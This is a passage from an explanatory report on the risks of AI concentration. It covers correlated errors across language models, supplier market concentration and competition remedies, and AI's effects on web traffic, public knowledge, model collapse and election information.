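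Their argument is convincing where places are limited and nobody can take two. They extend it to college admissions and, roughly, to lending, and leave medicine to future work. It applies poorly to the 40 hospitals, because when a triage assistant misses a heart attack, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. A patient who then goes to another hospital with the same assistant may also be misdiagnosed there.

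### Lost information, and pooling it again

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a monoculture can waste information. If 30 firms judge applicants separately, they collect 30 imperfect opinions, while a shared algorithm supplies only one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of a market with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate.

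Hedden and Raghavan consider a related objection about exploration, which is perhaps the strongest. Suppose a hiring platform shows a good candidate to a few recruiters who happen to scroll past. The platform lowers its estimate of the candidate and stops showing the profile, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. With several separate platforms, one of them might give the candidate another chance. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which each firm always hired the person who looked best on the evidence so far. The firms that started with different information hired better people and together learned more about who was good.

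They answer both objections with an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. When they gave every firm the average of all the firms' estimates, hiring was better than in the polyculture, because each decision drew on all the firms' information. In the exploration test, pooling the initial information also produced better hires than the polyculture and identified the best candidates about as well.

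Hedden and Raghavan admit that such an ensemble may not be practical. If one firm used a personality test and another read candidates' social media, a central vendor would have to pay for both. To combine the opinions of human recruiters, it would have to ask every one of them, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an algorithm. On the other hand, Hedden and Raghavan's simulations assume that the separate judgements err independently, which makes the polyculture look better than it is. An ensemble of language models would also gain less if the models' errors were not independent.

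### How much a panel of models adds

If n models vote and the average correlation between their errors is r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With r = 0 that is n, and with r = 1 it is a single vote. However many models join, the panel can never be worth more than 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language models that judged how two sentences relate to each other. Five models were worth 1.96 votes and nine about 2.2, with a ceiling of around 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 AI judges that checked product data for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across families. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 votes, but it still outperformed each of its members.

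A panel of models can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases and could outvote the ones that were right. However, a buyer does not always know in advance which model will be best, and a vote at least avoids relying on the worst.

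Voting has worked better for software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining different models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompts.

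Different brand names are weak evidence that two models will make different errors. In a fact-checking test, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to replace. The largest gain came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a more decisive one, though the test covered only six set-ups. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that more varied groups of models fail together less, but models from the 20 providers studied differed too little for the effect to be large.

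Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why adding more models can't fix some shared errors. If a model misjudges someone because of chance events in its training, retraining it with different random choices can produce a second model that judges that person correctly. But if the data contained nobody like that person, every model trained on it may make the same mistake, and only new data can help.

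Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a heart condition with unusual symptoms. A random set of 1,000 patient records has a 37% chance of including no such patient, and a set of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. If a vendor trained ten models on the same 1,000 records, and those records included no such patient, all ten models would have the same gap.

### What a second supplier protects against

A second supplier helps most when the first one's service stops, and less when that service keeps running but gives wrong answers.

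| What goes wrong | Does a second supplier help? |
|---|---|
| The first model is unavailable | Yes, if the two services do not depend on the same cloud or network |
| The developer withdraws the model | Yes, if the deployer has already tested the replacement |
| An update makes the model worse | Usually, because the other developer's model has not changed |
| Someone finds a way to trick the model | Partly, since some tricks work on several models |
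| The model misjudges an unusual case | Partly, depending on how differently the two models err |
| The training data lack a group of patients | Little, if both developers used similar data |

For the first two failures, the second model can stay on standby. To catch wrong answers, it has to run alongside the first, which costs more and gives the nurse a second opinion to deal with.

Suppose two triage models each misjudge the urgency of 100 cases among the same 1,000 patients. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 10 patients. With the correlation of 0.34 that *SynthAVE* measured between models from different families, both would be wrong about 41, and with the 0.53 it measured within a family, about 58. The correlations come from checking product data, so these patient counts only illustrate the scale.

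Even at 0.34, the second model would disagree with the first on 59 of its 100 mistakes. If the hospital told nurses to look again whenever the models disagreed, they could catch some of those mistakes, but they would also have to recheck about 59 patients whom the first model had judged correctly. The models would agree on the other 41 mistakes, so nurses would not be told to look again, and they might be less inclined to question a judgment that both models shared.

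## Market concentration among AI suppliers

A hospital that wants a second supplier needs one that is good and independent of the first. Such suppliers are harder to find in a concentrated market, where a few companies make most of the sales.

### Why there are so few suppliers

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose training costs $500 million a year and serving each customer costs $10. A developer with 50 million customers breaks even at $20 each, while one with 5 million has to charge $110. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found a sign of this in actual prices. When training cost 10% more, prices were only about 4% higher, because developers spread the cost over more users. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds that today's products steer people towards one interface for everything, so a small company with the best model for a narrow task may still struggle to find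 customers.

Chips are scarce and expensive. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those processors to their memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Data centres also need electricity, and in the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

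A company with a popular product can put its AI in front of people who never looked for it. Google can do this through its search engine, Android phones and the Chrome browser. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set special rules for the company. Cen and colleagues report that the decision also covers Google's AI-generated search answers.

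A company that has adapted its data, workflows, security and staff training to one supplier has to redo much of that work to move to another, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. The CMA found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers switch suppliers each year.

Cloud and chip companies have also invested heavily in AI developers, which then spend large sums with them. Cen and colleagues list many such ties. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia invested in xAI, which had built a supercomputer from 100,000 Nvidia chips. These deals help a young developer pay for computing power, but they can tie it to its investor. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that cloud partnerships could make it harder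 for developers to switch cloud providers and for rival developers to get computing power. The ties can loosen, however, and OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud too.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. In 2023, US authorities lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

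Measured market concentration depends on the layer of the value chain. Suppose ten vendors each have 10% of the market for triage assistants. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 10 × 10², or 1,000, which suggests healthy competition. But if eight of them build on one developer's model and the other two on models from two other developers, the shares at the model level are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the index is 6,600. A hospital that changed vendors could easily end up with the same model.

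Akimitsu applied the index to several layers, using figures available in July 2026:

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on the platform OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | 10,000 |

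Akimitsu concludes that the public debate concentrates on models when the real bottlenecks are further up the supply chain. The evidence about chips is strong, but the figure for models comes from a single platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Its customers are probably more willing than most to try different suppliers. Business spending on models shows a very different pattern.

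### Who has the customers

Two of the best-known estimates of business spending on AI come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates what companies spend on models through APIs in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

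A third source counts customers instead of money. Ramp, a business payments company, records which AI suppliers its clients pay, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives its figures for October. They cover more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). For consumers, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate of visits to six chatbots on the web and in apps.

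| What the figure measures | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on models through APIs | To September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Large companies' spending on models | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI about 56% | a16z |
| US businesses that pay each supplier | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Ramp, in Kharazian |
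| Consumer sessions with six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81% | Graphite, in EconoTimes |

Each investor's figures put the company it backs in the lead. Menlo put OpenAI's share of 2025 spending at 27%, about half of a16z's figure. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. An earlier Menlo report covered larger US companies and successful AI start-ups, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, while a16z surveyed only companies with revenue of at least $500 million. A few heavy users can also shift the totals, since 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

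Consumer figures vary just as widely. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. It is implausible that ChatGPT's share rose from under 50% to over 81% by September, so the two figures must measure different things. For example, someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but accounts for about 30 ChatGPT sessions a month and only one Gemini session.

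The trend is disputed too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calculates that the index for models fell by 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. It calls the market "moderately concentrated", which is true only under the old threshold of 2,500. Menlo's market-share figures imply that the index rose from about 2,770 to 4,070 within a year. Cen and colleagues, who counted business ties instead of revenue, found that the best-connected tenth of companies has generally increased its share of those ties since the end of 2023.

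Two or three developers have most of the business under any of the estimates. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that competition authorities in the US and the EU are now looking into several parts of the AI industry. France's Autorité de la concurrence published an opinion on competition in AI agents (*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*). In December, it reported on a summit of G7 competition authorities about the key inputs into AI.

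### Prices and lock-in

There is little sign so far that concentration has made models more expensive. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, fell 21% in a month. Customers choosing cheaper models could explain part of this fall, but the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly in October. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, cites sharply falling prices and the fact that market leaders keep losing their lead as evidence of competition.

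New suppliers can still grow quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October. But SpaceXAI belongs to one of the world's richest technology groups, so its success is weak evidence that a company without its own data centres could do the same.

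Many businesses also use more than one supplier. In Ramp's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for AI, 44.8% pay Anthropic, and 40.6% pay OpenAI. At least 28.6% of businesses, or about half of those that pay for AI, must therefore pay both. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from earlier Ramp data that companies switch easily when another model is better or cheaper.

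A company that pays two AI suppliers can't necessarily swap one for the other. An office worker can open a different chatbot in seconds, but a vendor of medical triage software that changes its model has to rewrite its instructions, test them on past cases and perhaps get a regulator's approval again.

Vendors face a further risk when their supplier is also a competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) sets out when a developer profits from favouring its own products over those of customers that depend on its API. The developer could do this without raising its prices, for instance by keeping its newest model for its own products for a few months. The analysis is theoretical and assumes one dominant developer, whereas the market in 2026 has three large ones.

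The market for AI coding tools deserves particular attention. Menlo estimates that sales of AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. This raised the developers' share from about 22% to 71%. The developers may have made better tools, and independent companies' sales also grew quickly, but those companies now buy a crucial input from much larger rivals.

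### Dependence on a supplier's decisions

The evidence for this harm is more direct. One example is Anthropic's initial prompt-sharing rule for Claude Fable 5. Another is from June 2025, when Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of the direct model access it relied on. Reports at the time suggested that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a competitor, but Windsurf's customers had no part in the decision.

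Losing an input can do far more damage than paying more for it. Akimitsu explains this with a standard economic result: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If the triage vendor spends 5% of its budget on access to the model and the developer doubles its price, the vendor's costs rise by 5%, which it can probably absorb. But if the developer ends access, all 40 hospitals lose the assistant until the vendor has another model ready.

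The same reasoning applies much further up the supply chain. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a large price rise would hardly matter, but manufacturers of these chips can't do without it. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

Open-weight models offer some protection, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that a hospital already has. In Menlo's data, open-weight models account for 19% of business use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity in July 2026. A hospital that runs an open-weight model still needs chips or a cloud supplier and depends on the developer for future versions.

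According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), over 80% of deployments rely on just three developers. The paper raises this as a concern for insurers, since one defect could lead to claims from many customers at once.

### Economic and political power

Menlo estimates that the leading developers receive 69% of what businesses spend on AI, up from 50% a year earlier. That money can pay for the next model, acquisitions and lobbying. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. This argument about large companies in general is a good reason to watch AI developers, but it doesn't establish how much influence they have gained over any particular law.

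Governments can gain power from concentration too, as China's gallium restrictions show. Akimitsu finds that the organisations releasing leading models score only about 490 on the index because there are many of them, but over 5,000 when grouped by country because nearly all are in the United States or China. A European hospital with several suppliers could still lose them all to one export ban.

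AI could also concentrate markets outside the software industry. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 companies whose AI agents each chose among 20 freight carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier. Limited capacity and rising prices then spread requests across more carriers. Using models from three developers instead of one had no clearly detectable effect, but showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third. If the agents behave like this outside a simulation, a platform that decides what they see could have more influence over a market than the developers of their models.

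### Whether a few large developers are easier to oversee

Some people see an advantage in concentration. A government can inspect five developers more thoroughly than 500, and if few companies make advanced chips, it can find out who is buying them and block some sales. Akimitsu cites earlier work by Sastry and colleagues that makes this argument about computing power. In contrast, the EU's top antitrust enforcer said in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

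The case for having few developers is strongest for dangers that a single model can cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because each additional developer is another chance for a safeguard to fail. The case is weaker for systemic risks. If most emergency departments relied on one developer, a regulator that found a serious fault could hardly order the model offline without causing the disruption it wanted to prevent. A government doesn't have to accept concentration at every layer of the supply chain to keep control of one, since a few chip makers could coexist with many competing vendors.

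### What each actor can change

A developer can make it easier for customers to leave, for example by giving longer notice before it retires a model, though no developer will give up market share to make the market safer. A vendor can build its product to work with two developers' models and tell hospitals which ones it uses.

A single hospital's choice of supplier has almost no effect on market concentration. If a hospital that accounts for 0.01% of business spending on models moved all of it from Anthropic to Google, the concentration index, which is about 4,070 on Menlo's figures, would fall by less than one point. The hospital still has good reason to ask for a tested fallback to protect its own patients.

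Governments and large health services buy much more. If public bodies accounted for 5% of spending and made the same move, the index would drop by 410 points but remain at twice the US threshold. Procurement rules would probably achieve more through the conditions they set. A public buyer could require vendors to name the model they use, let hospitals export their data, and prove that the product works with a second model.

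### Competition remedies

Portability means that customers can take their data and settings to another supplier. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers leave. Data are easier to move than instructions, which may work less well on a model they weren't written for. Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. With a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol, a vendor can change models without rebuilding every connection to a hospital's records. *Beyond Monoliths* also proposes software that sends each request to whichever specialised model suits it, so that small developers could compete without training a model that does everything.

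Regulators can also act on distribution. Stan (2026), in *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*, reports that the CMA wants Google to include AI assistants on the screens where UK users choose a search service on Android and Chrome, and to have users choose again every year. That would reduce Google's advantage but might also benefit ChatGPT, which is already the largest chatbot.

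Merger control can stop concentration from getting worse. When two competitors merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by twice the product of their percentage market shares. If OpenAI and Google combined their API businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 31 × 9, or 558 points. US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

The index doesn't change when a developer buys one of its customers or a cloud company invests in a developer, so authorities have to judge those deals in other ways. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a developer and a company that deploys its model. The merged company no longer pays a licence fee, so it gains more from adapting the model to its needs. But if it then uses only its own model, it can't benefit when a newcomer offers one that is easier to adapt. The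 merger can help or harm, depending on which effect is larger.

Companies and regulators disagree about how early to intervene. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. CCIA's *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (2026) argues that the EU should instead apply ordinary competition law to generative AI after a problem appears. Rules written in advance may fit a fast-changing market badly, but competition cases can take years, and a vendor that has lost access to the model it relies on may not survive that long.

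A government could lower the cost of entry by building public data centres where universities and small companies could train models at a low price. These users would depend less on the large cloud companies, though the government would probably have to buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach many of those suppliers, because they are abroad or under state control, and that governments would have to use industrial policy to build alternatives.

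## Effects on news, search and public knowledge

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. In May 2024 it began showing American users AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the usual links. The summaries draw on other people's pages, which lose visitors when readers stop at the summary and stay on Google.

Public information is a shared resource. Reading an encyclopedia article doesn't use it up, but somebody has to write, correct and update it. Visitors provide much of the money and labour for this by seeing advertisements, subscribing, donating or fixing mistakes.

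AI can damage public knowledge in four ways. Its answers can replace the website visits that support new work. Models can learn from other models' output instead of from people's observations. The same error can reach very many readers. Text and video that take little effort to make can pile up faster than anyone can check them. One skipped visit or one weak research paper does almost no harm, so the damage depends on how many people use AI in the same way.

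### Answers that replace visits

Suppose a gardening website gets a million visits a month, 600,000 of them through Google. It earns €10 per thousand visits, or €10,000 a month, and costs €9,000 a month to run. If Google sends 40% fewer visits, the site loses 240,000 visits and its monthly income falls to €7,600. The owner then has to cut back or close the site, and if it closes, the AI summaries lose a source.

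The clearest evidence that summaries cause such losses comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. In early 2026 they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews from Google's results for a random part of the group. Over two weeks, when a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on ads didn't change. People who saw the summaries did not rate their searches as better or easier than the others did, and they stayed no longer on the sites they visited.

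The 39.8% applies only to searches that produce a summary. If half of all searches produced one, and those searches would otherwise lead to as many clicks as the rest, the overall loss would be about 20%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and ran a similar comparison with French. Most readers of the German and French editions live in countries where AI Overviews were not yet standard. After the American launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, from May 2026, quotes an older estimate of about 15%.)

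About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, American visits fell by nearly 14%. Google disputes the study's measure of visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

Figures for news sites show larger declines but are weaker evidence of the cause. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that search visits to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline. Small publishers lost the most. Over two years, search visits fell by 60% for sites with up to 10,000 page views a day and by 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Chartbeat figures in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026).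 Changes in Google's ranking of sites or in readers' habits could explain part of these declines.

Readers from other sources can also make up for some of the lost search visitors. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that more people came through links on the same site or in private messages, which kept the drop in total page views to 6% in a year, a decline it describes as normal. A small site that people discover only by searching usually can't count on such readers the way a well-known newspaper can.

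Chatbots send even fewer visitors to other sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the browsing of American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of the ChatGPT sessions didn't involve looking things up, and a request for help with a cover letter, for example, doesn't take a visit away from another site. But twenty to thirty weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo were down by about 39%. Sites that rely on advertising also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's visitors than of Google's.

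In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of respondents across 27 countries and territories used chatbots for news. Almost half of these users (4% of all respondents) said they often or always clicked through to the source. However, they are unusually keen on news, and people tend to overstate how often they check things.

Wikipedia relies on unpaid writers, so it loses labour as well as donations when visits fall. Volunteers typically start by reading an article, spotting an error and clicking "edit", according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026). Henner, a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, and Henner argues that AI sped up the decline but did not start it, pointing to younger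 people who scroll through short posts instead of searching. According to the Pew Research Center, the foundation put more of the blame on AI when it reported in October 2025 that human page views were down by about 8% in a year.

Question-and-answer sites depend on volunteers too. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch. They compared it with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and on mathematics forums. A programmer who solves a problem on Stack Overflow leaves the solution for others with the same problem. If a chatbot helps instead, the solution stays in a private conversation, and the chatbot's developer may be the only one else able to learn from it.

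Some sites gain, however. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that AI search increased activity on the discussion site Reddit. The proposed explanation is that a summary can replace a fact but not other people's experiences, so someone who reads that opinions differ on a brand of running shoe may visit Reddit to join the discussion. The gain shrank when Google offered a more conversational form of AI search, which could answer more follow-up questions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that AI Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, following a data deal between Google and Reddit.

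A publisher can do little about this alone. If the gardening site withdraws its pages from AI Overviews, Google can write the summary from other gardening sites, and readers still won't visit the site. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that a right to opt out would bring back much traffic. Payments for content would help, but large publishers can negotiate them more easily than small ones. If all the good publishers withdrew together, the summaries would get worse, which would give Google a reason to bargain but leave readers worse informed in the meantime.

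Google can change more. Agarwal and Sen found that the losses came mainly from summaries at the very top of the page, so moving the summaries down or making their links more prominent might restore some visits. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that competition authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India are examining how AI search affects publishers. In September 2025, an American judge refused to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products, because no publisher had testified.

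### Models that learn from other models

As AI text spreads across the web, developers collect more of it as training data. In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models can degrade over many generations of training on AI text, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

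In the simplest case, the model is a curve rather than a language model. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², a measure of spread. The first model is a curve fitted to the heights of a sample of n people. The old data are then discarded, and the next generation is a new curve fitted only to n heights drawn from the first curve.

Each sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fitted curve is on average a little too narrow. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) in each round, and after t rounds it is

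σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A standard deviation in height of 10 cm would shrink to about 6 cm, and the share of people at least 20 cm taller than average would fall from one in 44 to about one in 2,100. Rare cases disappear first, and in a language model these could be a minority dialect or an unusual symptom.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value.

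Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't have to discard old data. If they add each generation's output to everything collected before, the newest batch in round k is only 1/k of the total and moves the average much less. In the height example, the expected loss in round k drops from 1/n to 1/(nk²), so the total loss stays small and finite however long the process runs.

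| Rounds (n = 100) | Variance left if new data replace the old | Variance left if new data are added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard method of prediction. The part of the error that comes from noisy data grows without limit if each generation replaces the data, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original size if each generation adds to the data. Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern.

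Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions assume conditions that developers don't create in practice. Developers keep old data, filter new data and deliberately train on model output that they can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The best models have kept improving while AI text has spread.

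So a complete collapse looks unlikely, but keeping old data only preserves what people had already written. A model trained on everything up to 2026 and any amount of its own output has no information about how patients reacted to a drug that came out in 2027. Somebody has to observe those reactions and publish them, and the loss of visits makes that work harder to pay for.

### The same errors in many answers

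When a local newspaper prints a mistake, all its readers can see it, and one of them may write in to complain. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people in separate conversations that nobody else sees. Switching to another chatbot may not help, because different models tend to make similar errors.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. One answer in five had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. The test used free versions from spring 2025, and today's models are much better, so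 the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. They are better evidence of how errors spread, since the broadcasters saw similar problems across languages and countries.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published by NPR in November 2026, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. The wide range shows that some developers handle these questions much better than others. The 14% average doesn't show whether the chatbots got the same questions wrong, which would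 make checking one against another less useful to voters.

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, so the difference doesn't prove that use creates trust.

There is little evidence so far that models' errors have changed what people in general think. Spiro's forecasting study found no clear influence of AI on human forecasters. It also compared the subjects on which people and models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and were less alike afterwards. Spiro infers that the models picked up their biases from human writing, which is plausible but still a guess, because the study compared only five subject areas. If so, models might repeat old errors more than they invent new ones, and repeat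 them to people who would otherwise have heard a different view.

### More material than people can check

Checking a text used to take less effort than writing it. AI has reversed this for many kinds of text, and the checkers are often volunteers. The maintainer of curl, for example, had to work through Project Glasswing's reports to find out that more than half described no security flaw.

The research archive arXiv has the same problem on a larger scale. Scientists post papers there before journals review them, and moderators check that each one is suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Spending five minutes on each paper would take about 3,400 hours a month, the work of some 20 full-time moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access,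 and AI* that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October according to *Times Higher Education*, though they might have risen further without the limit. The limit affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers, and a research group can have a different member submit each one. It also applies equally to a careful scientist with three good results and someone who generates dozens of papers. AI also helps people do real research and write in a second language, so more papers are not bad in themselves. But moderators have to look at a paper before they know it's weak, and good papers wait in the same queue.

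arXiv can at least refuse a paper. Nobody has that power over political videos, and journalists and researchers have to find the AI-made ones among everything else that campaigns publish. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to *Fortune*. Some of this was harmless, such as generated scenery in place of stock footage. Other videos were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave.

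### Small measured effects on beliefs and votes

Many researchers think the danger to elections has been exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that supply was never what limited the spread of misinformation, since people who want it can already find plenty and most others get their news from a few familiar outlets. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI.

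Conversations with a chatbot can be more persuasive than a fake video. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few undecided voters do outside a study. If both parties use such chatbots, much of the effect may also cancel out.

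The sceptics' case is therefore strong on persuasion by fakes, but weaker on wrong information about how to vote, which can stop people voting without changing their opinions. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a registration deadline and 14% get a wrong answer. If one in 50 of those 14,000 relies on it and misses the deadline, 280 people lose their vote. A survey of voters' beliefs would not detect this. Losing 280 votes would hardly matter in a national election, but it can decide a local one.

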